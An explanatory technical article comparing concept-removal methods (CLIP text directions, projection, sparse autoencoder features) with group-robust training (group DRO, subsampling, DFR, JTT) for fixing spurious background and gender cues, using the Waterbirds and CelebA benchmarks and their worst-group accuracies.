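# Removing spurious visual concepts from image classifiers and CLIP, compared with group-robust training

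## Spurious cues, worst-group accuracy and concept directions

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually make one by training a neural network on labelled pictures, and the network can learn to use any feature of those pictures that helps predict the label. A spurious attribute is a visual feature that goes with a class in the data but does not define it. For example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in them, so a network can classify most of them correctly by detecting water, but it then misclassifies a gull standing in a field.

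Researchers repair such classifiers in two broad ways. The first is to find the vector or unit inside the model that tracks water, then delete it or use it to choose data for retraining. The second is to label the images by class and background, then give rare combinations as much weight as common ones during training.

The comparison matters to AI safety because it tests, on a small scale, whether knowing a model's internal features lets people fix its behaviour on unfamiliar data better than labelled examples do. Much interpretability research rests on the hope that it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) starts from the premise that interpretability and steerability are "crucial to AI safety". Bird photographs are an easy test case because the fault is known, the feature responsible is easy to name, and both kinds of repair are measured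 by the same score. If deleting the feature cannot match using a few hundred labelled pictures here, that is a bad sign for harder cases. It is perhaps not a decisive one, because people cannot label examples of a fault they haven't noticed, and the internal features may then be the only evidence they have.

### Two benchmarks and their rare groups

Most papers in this area test on the same two datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water scenes and 95% of the landbirds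 appear on land scenes.

The second dataset, CelebA, consists of celebrity faces. In the standard task, the class is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious attribute is gender as the dataset's annotators recorded it. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies gender and treats blond hair as the spurious attribute, so its CelebA scores are not comparable with scores from the standard task.

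A group is the set of all images that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute. Each dataset therefore has four, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
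| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds training set, or 95.0%, but wrong on every landbird over water and every waterbird on land.

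The correlation in CelebA is more lopsided, because being a man is much stronger evidence against being blond than being a woman is for it. In the training set, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond. Relying on gender therefore lowers accuracy almost entirely on blond men. A classifier that misclassified every blond man and nobody else would still score 99.1% on the training set.

For this reason, researchers report worst-group accuracy alongside average accuracy. It is the share of correct answers in whichever of the four groups the classifier does worst on. Both of the imaginary classifiers above have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

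The worst group on CelebA is usually the 180 blond men in the test set. A single photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a point, and the sampling error at 88% accuracy is about 2.4 points, so a two-point gap between methods is weak evidence that one is better. Average accuracy depends on the weight given to each group. Sagawa and colleagues gave each class in the Waterbirds test set equal numbers of land and water scenes to measure the rare groups well, then weighted the group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set. The background-only classifier scores 95% with that weighting and 50% on the raw test images. The choice of weights doesn't affect worst-group accuracy, but average accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same weighting.

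### How ordinary training produces the gap

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the network weights with the lowest average loss over the training images, the loss being a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. On Waterbirds that average is

(3,498 L₁ + 184 L₂ + 56 L₃ + 1,057 L₄) / 4,795

where L₁ to L₄ are the mean losses of the four groups, in the order of the table. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the sum's weight and waterbirds on land 1.2%.

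In their main experiment, Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified all the Waterbirds training images correctly, including the 56 rare ones. On test images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The network had fitted the rare images without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. Stopping training early gave worse results. After one pass through the Waterbirds data, ERM scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, and it did poorly on the rare training images as well. Their remedy, group DRO, puts more weight on whichever groups have the highest loss.

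Low worst-group accuracy depends on how strong the cue is as well as how rare the minority images are. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of the data to make this trade-off exact. Each image has a class label y, which is +1 or −1, a core feature equal to y, a cue equal to Ba, and noise that averages to zero. Here a is +1 or −1 and equals y with probability ρ, while B is the strength of the cue relative to the core feature. The average image of class y then has core feature y and cue (2ρ − 1)By. Ignoring noise, the dot product of a minority image, where a = −y, with the average of its own class is 1 − (2ρ − 1)B². When this is negative, the image is closer to the average of the other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest average gets it wrong. With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, this happens once B exceeds about 1.05, when the cue is only slightly stronger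 than the bird.

The ERM baseline also varies between papers. Li and colleagues report 72.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%, both with ResNet-50. A method's gain over ERM therefore depends heavily on which baseline it is compared with.

### CLIP: a classifier made of sentences

Many of the repairs that work on concepts use CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector x, its embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector t of the same length. Training used about 400 million images with their captions from the web. For a batch of N images and captions, and with all vectors scaled to length 1, the model's probability that image i belongs with caption j is

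exp(β xᵢ·tⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·tₖ)

where β controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. Training pushes this probability up for the true pairs.

The result can classify pictures without any further training. Write one prompt per class, say "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", encode both, and give each image the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity with it:

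cos(x, t) = x·t / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

A zero-shot classifier compares an image embedding x with a text embedding of each class prompt. With two classes and unit-length prompt embeddings t₁ and t₂, it predicts "waterbird" exactly when x·(t₁ − t₂) is positive. The difference w = t₁ − t₂ plays the same role as the trained weights in a linear classifier, and we can call it the class direction.

Those weights were not trained on Waterbirds, so the 95% rule in its training set cannot explain their errors on the rare groups. You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, measured a large pretrained CLIP's accuracy at 93.5% on average and 54.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds, and at 85.0% and 70.6% on CelebA. The likely reason for the Waterbirds gap is that web pictures with captions about waterbirds mostly show water too. Training CLIP's last projection layer with ERM raised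 worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only slightly, to 57.9%. On CelebA it raised average accuracy to 94.3% but lowered accuracy on the worst group, blond men, from 70.6% to 23.3%.

### Concept directions and projection

A concept direction is a vector v in a model's activation or embedding space along which a concept varies. If the concept is the background, for example, moving an embedding one way along v makes it more like a water scene, and moving it the other way makes it more like a land scene. The existence of such directions is an assumption, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) call the linear subspace hypothesis in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. The hypothesis is that concepts occupy linear subspaces of a model's embeddings. A direction estimated from images with and without the concept is called a concept activation vector. In CLIP, one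 can also get a direction from text, by subtracting the embedding of "a land background" from that of "a water background". *PRISM* (2025) uses text, on the view that a CLIP image embedding contains a core part that the class depends on and a spurious part, and that text can locate the spurious part.

Removing a direction takes one line of algebra. Let v have length 1, and subtract from x whatever multiple of v leaves nothing along v. That means choosing α so that v·(x − αv) = 0. Since v·v = 1, α must equal v·x, and the projected vector is

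x′ = x − (v·x)v

For a unit vector v, the projection x′ = x − (v·x)v is the vector closest to x among those perpendicular to v. To remove several directions, one replaces them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space and subtracts the component of x along each. Projecting the image vector or the class direction gives the same dot product, because x′·w and x·w′ both equal x·w − (v·x)(v·w). CLIP's cosine similarity makes this slightly more complicated, because projection shortens different prompt embeddings by different amounts and one must decide whether to rescale them.

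Projecting out a spurious direction also removes part of any class direction that is not orthogonal to it. In two dimensions, let the spurious direction be v = (1, 0), and let the class direction w have length 1 and cosine c with v, so that w = (c, √(1 − c²)). Projection removes the first coordinate and leaves (0, √(1 − c²)), so the share of squared length that remains is 1 − c². This share is 91% at c = 0.3, 36% at c = 0.8, and less than 10% at c = 0.95.

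Suppose c = 0.8, so w = (0.8, 0.6), and the second coordinate represents the bird. A typical waterbird on water, at (1, 1), scores 1.4 and is classified correctly. A typical waterbird on land, at (−1, 1), scores −0.2 and is misclassified. After projection, the class direction is (0, 0.6) and both birds score 0.6. With random noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, projection raises accuracy on waterbirds over land from 42% to 84% and lowers accuracy on waterbirds over water from 92% to 84%. If 95% of the waterbirds are over water, average accuracy drops from 89% to 84%. The projection works as intended but still lowers the average because the background was informative about the common cases.

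The shrinkage does not change any decision by itself, since only the sign of the score counts, but it makes errors larger relative to the useful part of w. An error of 0.1 in some direction perpendicular to v is a tenth of the length of w before projection and, at c = 0.95, about a third of its length afterwards.

A high cosine between the class and background directions can mean that the class direction contains background information, which projection would fix, or that the estimated background direction contains bird information. The second error is easy to make on Waterbirds if v is estimated as the average embedding of training images with water minus the average of those with land. Waterbirds appear in 85% of the 1,241 water images but only 1.6% of the 3,554 land images. If an embedding is roughly a bird part plus a background part, the estimate therefore contains the whole background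 difference plus 84% of the bird difference. When those two differences are perpendicular and equally long, projecting out the estimate removes 41% of the bird difference and leaves 41% of the background difference, both measured by squared length. Averaging within each group first and weighting the groups equally avoids the problem, but requires knowing every image's group.

Holstege and colleagues describe the same side effect in text models, where erasing gender from CVs can damage the prediction of a person's profession because the two are correlated in the data. They propose a slanted projection that removes the concept but keeps the covariance between the embeddings and the task label. However, they also show that all projections that delete the same subspace lead to the same predictions if a linear classifier is refitted afterward without regularization. A similar thing happens in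 the example above. A slanted projection that sends v to zero and leaves w untouched turns the score into 5/3 of the second coordinate, while the ordinary projection gives 0.6 of it. The two scores differ only in scale, so every bird gets the same prediction from both. In more than two dimensions, the choice of projection can change the predictions if the classifier stays frozen, as CLIP's prompts do.

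### Sparse autoencoders

Both ways of finding a direction require someone to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces many candidate directions, which are named afterwards. SAEs are needed because single neurons are hard to use, since one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives the example of a neuron in a vision-language model that responds to both cellphones and rulers. A common explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, each as a combination of many neurons.

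An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a big dictionary. In the simplest version, which *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies to a vision model, the encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

The matrices E and D and the vectors e and d come from training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry zⱼ says how active feature j is on this input. The matching column of D, written Dⱼ, is that feature's direction in the original space. Training minimizes

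‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most of the zⱼ at zero. Joseph and colleagues expand 768-dimensional CLIP activations into dictionaries of 49,152 features. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) mentions a drawback of the penalty, which is that it suppresses weakly active features along with useless ones. The main alternative, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

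Setting zⱼ to zero removes a feature by taking zⱼDⱼ out of the reconstruction. Projection is similar, but it acts on every image and moves both land and water scenes to the middle of the land–water scale. An SAE feature for water is already zero when an image has no water, so deleting it does not change the representation of a waterbird in a forest. To help the classifier with that image, one has to find and delete the land features too.

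*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tests whether SAE features are cleaner than neurons by scoring each unit on how similar the images that activate it are to one another, with 1 the highest possible score. In each CLIP layer it examines, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE unit scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE had no more units than the layer had neurons. When people had to pick the more uniform of two sets of images, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. However, these results are for the best units in each layer, and a layer with a clean unit for parrots may not have one for lakes. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, still use SAE features for their debiasing method, because bias and task information are so entangled in CLIP's ordinary embeddings that removing one degrades the other.

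### The supervision a repair uses

Every repair needs some information about what to fix. It can come in six forms, and most methods use more than one.

- Class labels on training images. ERM needs these and nothing else. A zero-shot classifier gets by with the names of the classes.
- The name of the spurious attribute. A text direction in CLIP takes only a few words, but somebody has to know that the background is the trouble.
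- Attribute labels on training images. Combined with class labels they say which group each image belongs to, and group DRO cannot run without them. Less obviously, Joseph and colleagues use them to choose SAE features: they split the training images by attribute and keep the features that are more active, by some margin, on the side where the cue is present.
- Attribute labels on validation images. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits a network's last layer on group-balanced data of this kind. Many other methods use the labels only to choose their settings.
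- A language model's suggestions. *PRISM* is an example. The language model stands in for the person who would otherwise name the attribute, and its guesses may be wrong for the dataset at hand.
- A human's judgement, for instance from looking at the images that activate a feature most and deciding whether it belongs to the class. Blond hair is the class in the standard CelebA task and the cue in the reversed one, and nothing in the activations can settle which it should be.

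Validation labels are more useful on Waterbirds than their small number suggests, because the validation set has more examples of the rare groups than the training set. It has 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set, and 466 landbirds on water, compared with 184. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set so that they could compare training methods under stable settings. They warned that tuning for the worst group would be noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is what most people would have outside a benchmark.

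"Without labels" can mean several things. *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* says that existing repairs depend on extra data, retraining, labels, expertise or outside language models, and offers a method meant to need none of them. You et al. describe their method as free of group annotations, but they check worst-group accuracy on the validation set after every epoch and keep the best version, which requires an attribute label for each validation image. They also say that other annotation-free methods often need held-out group labels. The results table in Li et al. has separate columns for training and validation labels, and several such methods have a cross in both. Li et al. use no attribute labels and report the last version of their model rather than the best. However, they fit their correction on the validation images, which in Waterbirds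 already have equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class.

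## Group DRO and group-balanced retraining

Group DRO needs an attribute label for every training image and, in practice, for every validation image. Concept repairs have to match group DRO and two simpler methods, one that rebalances the data by group and one that refits only the last layer. All three use labels to give rare groups more weight, but they differ in how many images need attribute labels and how much of the network they retrain.

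### The group DRO objective

ERM minimizes the average loss over all images. Group DRO minimizes the largest of the group averages:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the network's weights and L_g(θ) is the mean training loss of group g. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the examples in the ERM average, but this objective equals their mean loss whenever that loss is the highest of any group.

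A maximum is awkward to train on, because it can jump from one group to another between steps. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight q_g, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and solve

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

This is the same problem, since the way to maximize a weighted average is to put all the weight on its largest term. The difference is that an algorithm can now move the weights gradually. Each step first updates the group weights and then the network:

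1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η L_g), then divide all the weights by their sum.
2. Change θ by −α Σ_g q_g ∇L_g, an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss.

The number η sets how fast the group weights change, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the weights start equal, η is 0.1, and a batch with images from all four groups gives the losses below.

| Group | Old weight | Loss | exp(0.1 × loss) | New weight |
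|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.250 | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.234 |
| Landbird on water | 0.250 | 0.9 | 1.094 | 0.254 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.250 | 1.6 | 1.174 | 0.272 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.250 | 0.3 | 1.030 | 0.239 |

Dividing each multiplier in the fourth column by their sum, 4.308, gives the new weights. The network then updates using the gradient 0.234∇L₁ + 0.254∇L₂ + 0.272∇L₃ + 0.239∇L₄. One update changes the weights little, but the multipliers compound. If the losses stayed the same for 20 steps, waterbirds on land would have 73% of the weight and landbirds on land less than 4%. In real training, the network improves on the heavily weighted group, so that group's loss falls and its weight stops growing.

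Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the single worst group at every step, was unstable. The training time of their own algorithm differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%. They also prove that it converges when the loss is convex, which roughly means that any local minimum is also a global one. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition, so the proof is only weak evidence that the algorithm converges for them.

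Giving all groups equal weight is simpler than group DRO but may not lead to the same solution. With a convex loss, some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution, although finding those weights is as hard as running group DRO. With a non-convex loss, there may be no such set. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which a compromise keeps both losses at or below 0.6, but minimizing any weighted average gives a solution that leaves one point with a loss of 1.0. In their experiments, equal weighting still achieved most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy, reaching 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO.

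### Weight decay, early stopping and group size

Group DRO can fail to improve on ERM when the network is large enough to drive its loss on every training image close to zero. Each of the four groups then has an average loss close to zero, so the ERM solution is already nearly optimal under the group DRO objective, which is the highest of those averages. With standard settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as ERM's. On Waterbirds it was 76.9%, against 60.0% for ERM, although Sagawa and colleagues summarize these runs as showing no improvement.

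The remedy is to keep the network from fitting every training image, for example with weight decay, a penalty λ‖θ‖² that keeps the weights small. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. ERM then no longer fit the rare images, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% and 37.8%. Group DRO still fit them because its objective depends on the worst group, and its worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% and 86.7%. Stopping training early had a similar effect, with group DRO reaching 86.0% and 88.3%.

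Even then, small groups generalize worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds run with strong weight decay, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term that depends on the number of training images n_g in the group:

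min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g]

The square root follows the usual form of theoretical bounds on overfitting, and C is a tunable setting. At C = 2, the best value found on Waterbirds, the extra term is 0.267 for waterbirds on land and 0.034 for landbirds on land, so the two groups count as equally bad only when the rare group's loss is 0.233 lower. At C = 4, the correction was too large and the model did worse on the large groups. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while lowering average accuracy by 2.9 points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

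### Subsampling and reweighting by group

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two much simpler ways to use the same group labels. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training. This leaves 56 images per group on Waterbirds, or 224 in total, which is less than 5% of the training set. On CelebA, it leaves a total of 5,548 images out of 162,770. Reweighting keeps all the images but samples those from smaller groups more often, so that a batch contains equal numbers from each group on average.

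Both did about as well as group DRO. Subsampling reached 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for group DRO in the same experiments. These differences are within the variation between runs. It is surprising that 224 photographs were enough. The most likely explanation is that the ResNet-50 had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either these benchmarks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data don't use it well.

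Subsampling also depends much less on regularization than reweighting and group DRO do. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, illustrates why. If it can separate the classes perfectly, long training without regularization brings it to the boundary farthest from the nearest images on either side. Counting some images ten times does not move that boundary, but deleting some can. The networks behaved similarly, and with only weak regularization, their worst-group accuracy averaged over two image and two text datasets fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 12 for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO.

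Early stopping makes reweighting resemble subsampling. The best reweighted Waterbirds model stopped training after about three epochs. If an epoch means 4,795 draws, training had used each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times, but only about 64% of the images of landbirds on land.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to balance the groups lowers worst-group error when the noise has heavy tails. The proof is for a linear classifier that maximizes the distance between its boundary and the nearest training examples. Intuitively, extreme examples fix the position of the boundary, and a large group contains more of them, so it pushes the boundary toward the small group.

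### Deep feature reweighting

DFR goes further and retrains only the network's last layer. Its premise is that ERM already learns to recognize the bird but gives the background too much weight in that layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by training ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey.

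| Match between bird and background in training | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It still recognized birds about as well as the other networks when the background gave no clue to the type of bird. Pretraining on ImageNet surely helps, though Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data without it.

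DFR first trains a network with ordinary ERM on the full training set, without attribute labels. It then discards the last layer and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small set of held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. The standard version takes these images from the validation set, whose smallest group has 133 images on Waterbirds and 182 on CelebA, so each fit uses 532 or 728 images. Because ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, many more than the number of images, DFR adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The strength of this penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it using half of the validation set, then refitted the layer ten times on different balanced subsets drawn from the whole validation set and averaged the weights.

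DFR scored 92.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, close to the 91.4% and 88.9% originally reported for group DRO, without any attribute labels on the training images. The methods' different sources of rare examples may partly explain these results. DFR fits its last layer on held-out images that group DRO uses only for tuning. On Waterbirds, these include 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in group DRO's training set. On CelebA, they include 182 blond men, compared with 1,387. Refitting the last layer on the original training images works worse.

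Refitting the last layer has limits. In one experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, and made the digit match the vehicle in every training image. The network learned so little about the vehicles that refitting could not recover the class well. Refitting worked when the digit did not match the vehicle in 1% of the training images, or when another digit or an item of clothing replaced the vehicle. In another experiment, they tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely on shape instead of texture. When the two conflicted, the original network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised that to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

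### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced the training labels with the mistakes of a first model. Their method, JTT, relies on the fact that a network stopped early tends to fit the images that follow the spurious rule and get many of the others wrong. It trains such a network with ERM for T epochs and collects the training images that it misclassifies in an error set E. It then trains a second network from the start on the loss

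λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ_i + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is the loss on image i and λ is a number above 1. In other words, the second network sees each of the first network's mistakes λ times per epoch and everything else once.

The error set is a rough substitute for group labels. On Waterbirds it included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these were only 19% of its roughly 257 images. About half of the images were waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious rule and were probably included because waterbirds of any kind are scarce in the training set. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. JTT therefore corrects the imbalance between classes as well as the one between backgrounds. Which images it picks within each group hardly matters, since swapping them for random images from the same groups lowered worst-group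 accuracy by only 0.7 points.

JTT reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, well above ERM but below the methods that train on group labels. Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. Li and colleagues mark JTT in their table as using no attribute labels, which is wrong for these scores.

### Published scores before 2025

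The next table gives worst-group accuracy from the papers that established the comparison. The figures are dated, but papers still quote them. All come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and "validation" includes methods that use labels only for tuning.

| Year | Source | Method | Attribute labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sagawa and colleagues | ERM | Validation | 63.7% | 47.8% |
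| 2019 | Sagawa and colleagues | Equal group weights | Training, validation | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| 2019 | Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO | Training, validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| 2021 | Liu and colleagues | ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| 2021 | Liu and colleagues | JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| 2021 | Idrissi and colleagues | ERM | Validation | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| 2021 | Idrissi and colleagues | Reweighting by class | Validation | 86.1% | 82.9% |
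| 2021 | Idrissi and colleagues | Reweighting by group | Training, validation | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| 2021 | Idrissi and colleagues | Subsampling by group | Training, validation | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| 2021 | Idrissi and colleagues | Group DRO | Training, validation | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| 2022 | Kirichenko and colleagues | ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| 2022 | Kirichenko and colleagues | DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |

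The ERM rows vary more than the rows for the repairs. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept whichever did best on the worst validation group. Plain ERM then came within two points of group DRO on Waterbirds and within about seven on CelebA. Their wider search probably explains much of the variation, but perhaps not all of it. Their best ERM run on CelebA used a weight decay of 0.1, the same value Sagawa and colleagues used when their ERM scored 37.8%. A gain over ERM is weak evidence for a method unless the ERM baseline was tuned the same way.

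### Training by group in 2025 and 2026

The reference scores for methods that use group labels have hardly changed. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes generating extra images, still lists DFR at its 2022 scores of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, and group DRO at 89.9% and 88.9%. Most newer work tries to extend these methods or use fewer labels.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add concept directions to group DRO. Their method, SCER, computes each group's average embedding during training. The difference between the two backgrounds' average embeddings within a class, averaged over the classes, gives a spurious direction Δs. The difference between the two classes' average embeddings on the same background, averaged over the backgrounds, gives a core direction Δc. Averaging within groups first keeps bird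 information out of the background direction.

SCER then penalizes a classifier that points along Δs and rewards one that points along Δc. For a classifier with a single weight vector β, let σ be the standard deviation of its scores and define s = β·Δs/σ and c = β·Δc/σ. The training loss is

Σ_g q_g L_g + λ₁s − λ₂c

The first term is the group DRO loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the other two. Park and colleagues justify those two terms with a model in which each group's embeddings follow a normal distribution of the same shape and the rare groups are almost absent from training. If the classifier leans toward the spurious direction, its error on the rare groups is Φ((s − c)/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With c = 3 and s = 1, this error is 15.9%. Reducing s to zero lowers it to 6.7% but raises error on the common groups from 2.3%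 to 6.7%, the same trade-off as in projection. The proof uses signed differences between group averages, but the method as printed takes their absolute values, so the formula motivates the loss but does not strictly apply to it.

With a pretrained ResNet-50 and group labels on both training and validation images, SCER scored 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. Park and colleagues list group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, but that figure comes from a later benchmark, and the original 2019 figure was 91.4%. On CelebA, SCER scored 2.4 points higher than group DRO in their table and tied with another recent method, ElRep. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so the 2.4-point gap could be due to chance. SCER's advantage is clearer on more extreme data, as in the coloured-digit experiments discussed below.

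Li and colleagues try to use how images cluster in place of attribute labels. Their method computes the average feature vector of each class in an ERM network, then splits each class in two according to whether an image lies closer to its own class average or to another's. When the background cue is strong enough, the images closer to another class's average are the ones with the unusual background. The midpoint between the averages of the two parts estimates where the class would be centred if both backgrounds were equally common. The method learns to rescale and shift each feature so that images move toward this midpoint, then refits the classifier with equal numbers of images from the two parts.

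This gave 91.12% on Waterbirds and 84.27% on CelebA with ResNet-50. The Waterbirds figure is close to that of group DRO, while the CelebA figure is about four points below those of DFR and group DRO. The result seems to depend on how the split is made, since forming the two parts at random reduced the Waterbirds score to 73.99%. The rescaling alone reached 87.85% and the balanced refitting alone 86.92%. On chest X-rays with no single known cue, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.21% to 70.21%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO. Its main weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that a weaker cue may leave too few images on the wrong side to reveal the groups, and so can still cause errors.

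*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also infers groups, and chooses its settings using a substitute for worst-group accuracy that needs no true group labels. Like DFR, *HSFM* (2026) freezes the feature extractor, on the premise that the failure often lies in the decision rule. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) handles data in which some class labels are also wrong. Such data is difficult for JTT because its error set would include mislabelled images, which JTT would then upweight.

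Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), an older method from 2023 that builds on DFR, uses losses in place of group labels. It refits the last layer on training images held out from the first stage, giving more weight to those with higher loss. Li and colleagues list it at 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA. The lack of group labels seems to hurt accuracy most on CelebA, as with their own method.

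These scores depend on the experimental set-up as well as the method. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of ERM ranges from 20% to 84% across experiments, and the paper's ResNet-50 scores differ widely from published ones. The paper departs from the usual set-up by refitting only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple training run, and by testing on a pooled set of images. It also excludes 33 of 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy fell below a minimum. The published figures are best read as what each method can reach under favourable conditions.

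### Small groups, several cues and validation labels

Giving rare images more weight does not add new ones. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that a small group covers its part of the distribution poorly however much weight it gets. They propose a rival method that generates new images, but their objection is sound. A network that sees the same 56 waterbirds thousands of times can memorize them, which is why group DRO needs strong regularization.

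If a group has no training images, group DRO has no loss to weight for it and subsampling has no images to keep. Park and colleagues tested this on ColorMNIST, a set of coloured digits with colour as the spurious attribute. They deliberately mislabelled 25% of the images, so even a perfect rule would score only about 75%. With one of the four groups missing from training, ERM scored 9.7% on the worst group, group DRO 44.1% and SCER 59.6%. SCER probably does better because it can still estimate the colour direction from the class that has both colours. When all four groups were present but colour matched the class 99% of the time, group DRO scored 38.7% and SCER 56.0%.

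With two classes and k two-valued spurious attributes, there are 2^(k+1) groups, so some groups quickly become small or empty as k grows. Suppose Waterbirds had three independent cues, each matching the class 95% of the time. Of its 1,113 training waterbirds, about 56 would have a mismatch on any given cue, about three on both cues in any given pair, and most likely none on all three. Someone would also have to label all three attributes. Bender and colleagues describe splitting the data into such small groups as a basic limit of DFR and similar methods.

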